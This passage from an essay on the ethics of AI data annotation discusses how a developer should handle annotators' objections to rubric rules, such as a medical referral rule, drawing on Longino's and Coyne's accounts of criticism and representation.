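The referral rule is different because it may hurt people who did not agree to it. Even here, the five tests only require the developer to consider the objection and give reasons, and it may still refuse. This requirement fits well with accountability, since whoever is responsible for a medical rule should be able to explain it. The developer's case is weakest when it claims both an unlimited right to set the question and human approval for the answers. If the rubric required annotators to prefer A, their choices are not independent evidence that people find A better.

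### Consistency and the cost of answering

Frequent revisions damage both the data and annotators' work. A project that reopened its rubric after every message might never produce a usable dataset.

But the tests do not require constant revision. In Longino's account, critics hold some standards constant while they question others. Managers can similarly fix the rubric for one batch of labels and consider disputes before the next. That delay is acceptable when the dispute is over the definition of "concise", but managers should be willing to stop in the middle of a batch if a rule may be hurting people.

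Answering disputes takes time too, especially for a developer with thousands of contractors. If 1% of 10,000 contractors each disputed a rule in a given month, the researchers would have 100 messages to answer. Many would probably concern the same few rules, so one published answer could serve many annotators. Lari's limits also help, because the researchers would not have to answer an argument again unless somebody added something new. Published answers also make it harder for a manager to tell each annotator that she is the only one who has complained.

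Stability also has a drawback. Longino points out that when everyone in a community shares an assumption, effective discussion among them can reinforce it. She therefore wants criticism from outside as well. Selecting annotators who agree with the researchers makes this problem worse.

### Annotators and the public

Annotators are not a representative sample of the people who use chatbots, so a developer might argue that their objections deserve no special weight. The annotator in the burn example does indeed have no mandate to speak for users, and her proposal might even hurt some of them. Someone who lives next to a hospital could spend too long on first aid when the best advice was to go there at once.

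This objection would succeed if she claimed the authority to decide the rule, but she is offering a reason, and a reason can be good whoever gives it. Longino argues that criticism may come from any number of points of view, and that a community harms its own knowledge if it arbitrarily excludes one of them. Coyne argues that often only people in the right situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them, so a developer looking for evidence of harm needs a diverse group more than a proportional one. One annotator from a remote area could reveal a problem that a large sample of city residents would miss.

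The developer can use the annotator's objection to locate a problem, but then has to find out how common it is and how a change would affect other users. It could ask a wider group how much of the remaining risk to accept. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, chosen for example because it is representative, selects the principles that a model applies. Such a body could consider the annotator's dispute alongside the developer's reasons for the referral rule, though she would still need a way to get the dispute onto its agenda.
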